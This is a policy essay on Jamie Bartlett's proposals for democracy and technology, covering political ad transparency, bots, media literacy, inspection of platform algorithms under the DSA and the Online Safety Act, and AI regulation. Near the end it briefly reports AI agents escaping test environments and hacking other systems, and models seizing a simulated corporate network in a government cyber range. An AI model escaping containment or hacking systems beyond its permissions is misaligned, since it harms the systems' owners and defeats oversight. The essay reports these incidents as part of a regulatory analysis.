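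The bans do not stop all political adverts. *The Houdini ads*, from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), describes one Hungarian video that ran as 30 nearly identical adverts. Meta at some point classed 21 of them as political, but not the other nine. When Meta applies the label after a campaign has ended, outsiders can see what the advertiser spent, but the advert has already reached its audience. Cypriot researchers searched the ad libraries of Meta, Google and TikTok for the names of candidates and parties in Cyprus's 2026 parliamentary election. They told Tech Policy Press, in *EU political ad rules leave elections open to foreign manipulation*, that election adverts were still on sale and that the platforms' detection was "not there yet". Liberties, a civil liberties group, notes that the Commission, in its guidelines under the Digital Services Act, expects a platform that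 bans political adverts to enforce the ban.

SeeCheck's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* describes a perverse result of the ban. A charity that obeys the rules disappears from the platform, while a less scrupulous campaigner continues with less scrutiny, because an advert not classed as political escapes the tools built to expose political adverts. The Digital Services Act limits the damage, since the undeclared advert should still be in the general repository, though without its price.

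Who Targets Me thinks that the EU overreached by regulating targeting, and that platforms would probably have kept selling political adverts under a law limited to transparency and checks on advertisers. Bartlett's register is close to that narrower law, and it would give platforms little reason to stop because it puts the duty on parties. Canada gives some reason for caution, however, because Google stopped selling political adverts there too after a law required platforms to do little more than keep a public register of them.

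### The British bill

The UK's Representation of the People Bill, which would also lower the voting age to 16, was an opportunity to require a register or a repository. The Commons passed it on 2 September 2026, according to Unlock Democracy's *Democracy campaigners warn of missed opportunities* (2026), and peers held their first full debate on it twelve days later. It was still in committee in the House of Lords in early December. By then the government had tabled almost 300 amendments, many of them highly technical changes to the rules on political money (Kambo, *Loose ends*, 2026).

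The UK government's *Imprints* (2026) lists three changes to the imprint rules:

- Campaigning organisations that spend too little to register with the Electoral Commission would need imprints on their unpaid posts. Individuals would remain exempt.
- The Commission would become the main enforcer of all imprint rules, a job it now shares with the police.
- Minor corrections to the guidance would no longer need approval from ministers and Parliament.

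None of these would give voters any information about targeting. Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to create a statutory repository of political adverts, with standards developed by the Electoral Commission, the data protection regulator and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Full Fact's version would require the largest platforms and search engines to publish each advert's content, cost, intended audience and targeting methods within 72 hours, and the National Archives to preserve the records permanently.

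The Rycroft Review, an independent inquiry into foreign interference in British politics, recommended that adverts name who paid for them as well as who promoted them. It wanted the government only to bring the companies together and encourage consistency between their advert libraries. Who Targets Me doubted that this would work, since years of discussion had produced no common standard. *Lord Doyle's amendment, After Clause 73*, published by UK Parliament, would instead extend the ban on political adverts on television and radio to online video and audio, which would prohibit some of the adverts Bartlett wanted to expose. Peers had not considered it by late November. Unless Parliament adds a repository to the bill before it becomes law, disclosure of targeting in Britain will remain voluntary.

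### Bots and the election-day holiday

Even a complete register of adverts would miss bots, which spread messages through ordinary posts. Bartlett wants companies and outside monitors to watch for bots and fight them, but it is hard to know when they have succeeded, because nobody can count the accounts that escape detection. The case for monitoring became stronger in December 2024, when Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election. Intelligence documents had described a coordinated TikTok campaign promoting the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu.

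British law on online manipulation deals mainly with foreign operations. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to act against content that amounts to the crime of foreign interference. A domestic campaigner who runs a thousand fake accounts may well not be covered. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risk of fake or automated use of their services, whoever is behind it.

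Outside monitors depend on the companies for data, and in some respects they can see less than they could in 2018. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data for researchers, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many of them used for tracking public posts. The researchers in Cyprus could not get the data they needed from X.

Making election day a public holiday would be far easier to verify, but Britain still holds its general elections on Thursdays, which are working days. Most EU countries vote on Sundays. A holiday might help people whose shifts keep them from the polls, though probably not many, since polling stations are open from 7am to 10pm and postal votes are widely available. The better argument may be that a day off would make voting a shared occasion, which would suit Bartlett's concern for a common culture. But a law can't make people spend the day together,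 and many would no doubt spend it at home.

### Teaching critical thinking

Bartlett was wary of his own proposal for schools. He told the Select Committee on Communications that every think-tank report, including one by his own centre, ends with a call for more education, and that a curriculum with room for everything would take 150 hours a week. He still wanted better teaching, but accepted that it "will never be enough". He said that people's cognitive biases affect how they filter information more than Google's algorithms do. Classes in media literacy, by which he meant the ability to tell truth from falsehood online, should therefore cover cognitive psychology as well as technology.

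Citizenship has been part of the national curriculum for secondary schools in England since 2002, but academies, which now make up most of those schools, have been free to depart from that curriculum. In November 2025 the government announced that it would also make citizenship, including media literacy, compulsory in primary schools. Teaching of the new curriculum is due to start in September 2028. The Online Safety Act strengthened Ofcom's duty to promote media literacy among the public, and Full Fact and Demos have helped MPs table an amendment that would give platforms a similar duty.

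Many of the first 16-year-olds to vote under the lower voting age will have left school before they can take the new lessons. Full Fact's *The Representation of the People Bill does not protect UK democracy* cites research by Full Fact and the charity Internet Matters in which half of 13- to 17-year-olds were confident that they could tell true political information from false, though they may be wrong.

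Experiments suggest that such teaching can work, but the amount matters. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) showed people a short list of tips for spotting false news. The tips made Americans 26.5 per cent better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones, and well-educated Indians online 17.5 per cent better, but had no effect in a largely rural area of northern India. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) ran the closest test of Bartlett's advice about psychology, using short videos about manipulation techniques such as scapegoating and false choices. When they ran the videos as adverts on YouTube, viewers became about 5 per cent better at recognising the techniques.

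A longer course in Bihar, another largely rural part of India, had more effect. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) tested four months of classes with about 13,500 pupils in 583 villages. The classes dealt with false claims about health, but four months after they ended the pupils were still better at telling true information from false, including about politics, and their parents had improved as well. The 150-hour week Bartlett complains about is therefore a practical problem, because schools would have to take the hours for a course like this from another subject, whereas a list of tips takes only a few minutes to read.

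## Inspecting platform algorithms and regulating AI

Bartlett thought better teaching would not be enough, and he also wanted the state to police the algorithms that choose what people read and watch. In their summaries on Goodreads, a reader named Daniel writes that governments would have the right to make spot checks, and another named Anna mentions enforced transparency.

Bartlett bases this argument on a comparison with newspapers, in a passage that Walker quotes. Newspapers have long traded in outrage, but they are legally responsible for what they print, and readers generally know their politics. An algorithm seems neutral and nobody can hold it to account, even though YouTube's alone shaped what 1.5 billion people were likely to see.

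Another Goodreads reviewer, Kester Ratcliff, was annoyed that Bartlett called algorithms "mysterious" instead of explaining how one works. The basic method is fairly simple. A recommender system (the algorithm that chooses and orders what each user sees on a platform) collects posts that might interest a user and predicts how likely that user is to click on, share or answer each one. It multiplies each prediction by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. From 2017 Facebook gave an angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like. The public learned this only from leaked documents four years later, but an official with a right to inspect the algorithm could have asked for the weight sooner.

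### What a spot check could find

An algorithm's code and weights only partly explain its results. In 2023 Twitter published much of its recommendation code, but without the trained models and users' data, outsiders could not work out what any particular person would see. Microsoft had made a similar point to the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications during its inquiry into internet regulation. According to the committee's report, *Regulating in a digital world* (2019), the company argued that even a detailed understanding of an algorithm would not explain its results, because these depend on other users' data. The committee therefore recommended "impact-based" audits, which examine the decisions an algorithm makes rather than how it makes them.

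As an example of what such an audit might catch, Margot James, then the digital minister, told the peers that some airlines' websites identified passengers with the same surname, seated them apart and then charged them to sit together. In Colvile's example, Facebook instantly showed him pages for two far-right parties, the National Front and the BNP, when he "liked" UKIP.

An inspector could repeat Colvile's test with several hundred new accounts, have them like the pages of different parties, and count what the site suggests next. The inspector would need no help from the company and could run the test without warning, much like a spot check. The test would not show whether the suggestions changed anybody's mind.

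The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches data and AI, gives other questions a regulator might ask, such as whether a platform disproportionately amplifies misinformation about Covid-19 or recommends harmful material to children. It found widespread agreement that regulators need to inspect platforms, but little agreement on what they should inspect or how.

### Liability and the fear of bad law

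Bartlett was more cautious about making companies liable for content. He told the Select Committee on Communications that platforms should not be liable for everything their users post, because that would more or less destroy most social networks. He wanted companies to remove illegal content quickly once someone had pointed it out, and thought Germany had a "reasonably good" model. German law gave large platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts and threatened fines of up to €50 million. He thought advertising might be different, since platforms take money to show it.

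The committee was less impressed by the German law. Its report records wide criticism that the law encouraged platforms to remove legal posts, and describes how Twitter suspended the satirical magazine Titanic for two days after it parodied a far-right politician. The criticism is persuasive, because a company that can be fined for leaving a post up but not for wrongly removing it has good reason to delete doubtful posts.

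Later laws are consistent with Bartlett's position on general liability and have more safeguards around deletion. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which replaced most of the German law, a platform is liable for an illegal post only if it knows about the post and fails to act quickly. It must also tell users why it removed their posts and let them appeal. Britain's Online Safety Act requires companies to have adequate systems for dealing with illegal content, but does not make them liable for each post.

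Bartlett also warned the peers that it would be "very easy to pass very bad laws" for the internet as it then was. He thought some of the pressure to legislate came from newspapers that had lost their advertising to technology firms. He expected that within ten years many platforms would run on blockchains, from which no company could delete anything. He worried that governments would then turn to draconian punishments for people who posted illegal material.

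More than eight years later, companies that can delete posts still run the largest networks. The forecast may yet come true, but it was a poor reason to put off regulating the platforms people were using. Colvile's worry about regulation has proved more accurate. He said large companies could afford the lawyers and moderators that new rules require, so regulation often "deepens the moat" around them.

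### Two systems of inspection

The DSA partly deals with Colvile's objection by reserving its heaviest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, the companies that run these services must assess the risks they create, including those from their recommender systems, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent auditors, whom the companies choose and pay, check whether they have complied. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data to study these risks.

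The European Commission can demand documents from a company, order it to explain how its algorithms work, or send inspectors to its offices. This is nearly the power Bartlett asked for, but the Commission can use it only within a legal investigation.

Brennan wrote in *Why Ofcom needs clear powers to audit Big Tech’s algorithms* that inspection was an essential but often overlooked part of the British bill that became the Online Safety Act. The New Statesman also published the argument that regulators would need similar powers against discriminatory hiring platforms and algorithmic price-fixing. The Act lets Ofcom make a company run a particular test on its algorithm and watch the results remotely. Ofcom can also appoint an outside expert to write a report at the company's expense. Senior managers can be prosecuted if their company does not answer Ofcom's demands for information.

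| | Digital Services Act | Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess risks | The largest platforms and search engines | Services of all sizes that host users' posts or offer search |
| Which risks | Illegal content, and harm to rights, elections, public debate, health and children | Illegal content and harm to children |
| Independent audit | Every year | Only if Ofcom orders an expert report or audits the company itself |
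| Researchers' access to internal data | Yes, after approval | Not in the Act; a 2025 law lets ministers create it |
| Maximum fine | 6 per cent of worldwide turnover | £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

The second row matters most for Bartlett's argument. He wanted to inspect algorithms because of their effect on a shared political culture, and only the EU's law requires companies to assess that effect. If Ofcom found that a feed made British voters angrier with each other, there would be no obvious duty for it to enforce unless the posts were illegal or harmful to children.

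### What the regulators have learned

The Commission issued the first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, two years after opening its case against X. It fined the company €120 million for misleading users with its blue "verified" ticks, keeping an inadequate archive of adverts and obstructing researchers' access to public data. None of these breaches concerned how X ranks posts, so the public learned nothing about its algorithm from the fine. The Commission had ordered X in January 2025 to hand over internal documents about its recommender system, and a year later it widened that part of the investigation to cover X's move to a system based on Grok, its sister company's AI model.

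The Commission's preliminary case against TikTok over addictive design was more informative. After studying the company's internal data and documents, officials concluded that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. Outsiders would have struggled to discover this with test accounts.

Inspection can fail at the first step if a company refuses to hand over information, and a regulator has much less power over a company with no staff or assets in its country. Ofcom asked 4chan, an American message board, for its assessment of the risks from illegal content and for details of its revenue. 4chan did not answer, and in October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000, with a further £100 a day for up to 60 days. The site's lawyers said it would not pay, and it sued Ofcom in an American court. Ofcom learned nothing about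 an algorithm, though there was little to learn because 4chan mostly lists discussions by newest reply.

### What a feed does to opinions

Academics have so far told the public more about X's feed than either regulator has. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, and their views became more conservative on which policies mattered most, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Their party loyalties and hostility towards the other side did not measurably change.

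Moving people in the opposite direction had no comparable effect. According to the researchers, this is because the ranked feed promoted conservative posts and showed fewer from traditional news organisations, so users began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was off. This might also help explain why an experiment during the 2020 American election found no significant change in polarisation after moving Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months.

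An inspector could use two tests from this work. The first compares the sources in a person's ranked feed with those in their chronological feed. The second measures what happens when someone starts using the ranked feed, because a company that tests only what happens when people leave it could wrongly conclude that it has no effect. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, but the result suggests that this option may come too late for someone whose list of followed accounts already reflects the algorithm's choices.

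The study is limited because it covered one country and X has changed its algorithm since 2023. Such changes are a good argument for repeated inspection, because a single audit would go out of date just as quickly.

### AI and the race with China

Bartlett lists AI regulation next to antitrust law. This fits his evidence to the Lords, where he said AI and internet-connected devices would accelerate the trends that produced Google and Amazon. Daniel's summary makes the proposal sound much more drastic, with governments controlling AI "just like nuclear bombs".

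Strict control could make it harder for democracies to win the AI race, as Bartlett wanted them to. He told the peers that China was investing a fortune in AI and did not worry so much about privacy, and that regulating democratically while staying ahead would be "a very, very difficult thing". He suggested, among other things, that government release more machine-readable data, and called the NHS probably the most incredible source of data for medical start-ups.

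The United States kept its nuclear weapons under strict state control while racing the Soviet Union, so a country can combine control with competition when the state owns the weapon. But private companies build the leading AI models and sell them to the public, so strict control may slow down the firms Bartlett wants to win. Verification is also harder for AI, because inspectors can measure uranium, but anyone who obtains an AI model's files can copy them.

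The EU's AI Act regulates AI much more like a commercial product than a weapon. Since August 2025, companies that release general-purpose models (which can do many kinds of task) have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also notify the Commission, test for and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. They do not need a licence to build or release a model.

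The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2028.

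The Act's first large test may be close. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers believed the Act's exemption for research covered such testing. If they are right, inspectors may be unable to act during testing, when these incidents happened. Dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons need supervision before they are put on sale.

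Britain has strong technical expertise in AI but little law governing it. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests leading models through voluntary agreements with their developers. In December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, however, and the network had no active defenders. Such testing is real inspection, and it arguably tells the public more than most audits of social media have. But the institute cannot make a company submit a model or stop it from releasing one.

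In July 2024 the British government promised legislation to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models. The next parliamentary session ended in spring 2026 without a government bill, and Britain still has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill to create an AI authority, but it did not become law.

Bartlett listed AI next to antitrust because he feared companies would gain power over public life. None of these measures deals with that concern, since a company could comply with every duty in the AI Act and still gain such power.

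### Did Bartlett influence the law?

The House of Lords Select Committee on Communications questioned Bartlett in person, and its report cites his evidence four times, on the sharp tone of online argument, default settings, technology monopolies and the danger of bad laws. None of the report's six chapters cites *The People Vs Tech*.

The strongest case that Bartlett influenced the committee concerns default settings. The report gives his view that they probably matter more than any other design issue, then immediately recommends the highest privacy and safety settings by default. But the committee went further than Bartlett, who as a witness had been unable to decide whether there should be legislation.

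On other subjects, the committee credits other people. The call for frequent, independent audits of algorithms came from a research group at Northumbria University. The committee also recommended reminders for people who had spent a long time online. Bartlett had suggested these too, but the report attributes the idea to Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics. Bartlett's warning about bad laws appears near the end of the report, and the committee responds two paragraphs later that inaction also causes problems.

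The report's most important recommendation was a legal duty of care for platforms, enforced by Ofcom. The committee took the idea from Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin of the Carnegie UK Trust, and it became the basis of the Online Safety Act. Bartlett had instead proposed quick removal of illegal posts and self-regulation of addictive design. He seems to have helped the committee describe the problem more than choose the remedy.

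### Bartlett's later work

Bartlett does not seem to have published a revised version of his twenty proposals. His 2022 book *The Missing Cryptoqueen* investigates OneCoin, a fraud that took billions of dollars from people who thought they were buying a cryptocurrency. The case is relevant to his earlier doubts about regulating blockchains because OneCoin had no working blockchain. It was a company with offices, bank accounts and a sales force, all of which ordinary regulators could have investigated.

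Bartlett's newsletter, *How to Survive the Internet*, and his 2026 book on chatbots both have titles aimed at the individual user. This is a change of emphasis from *The People Vs Tech*, whose proposals were mostly for the state to carry out.
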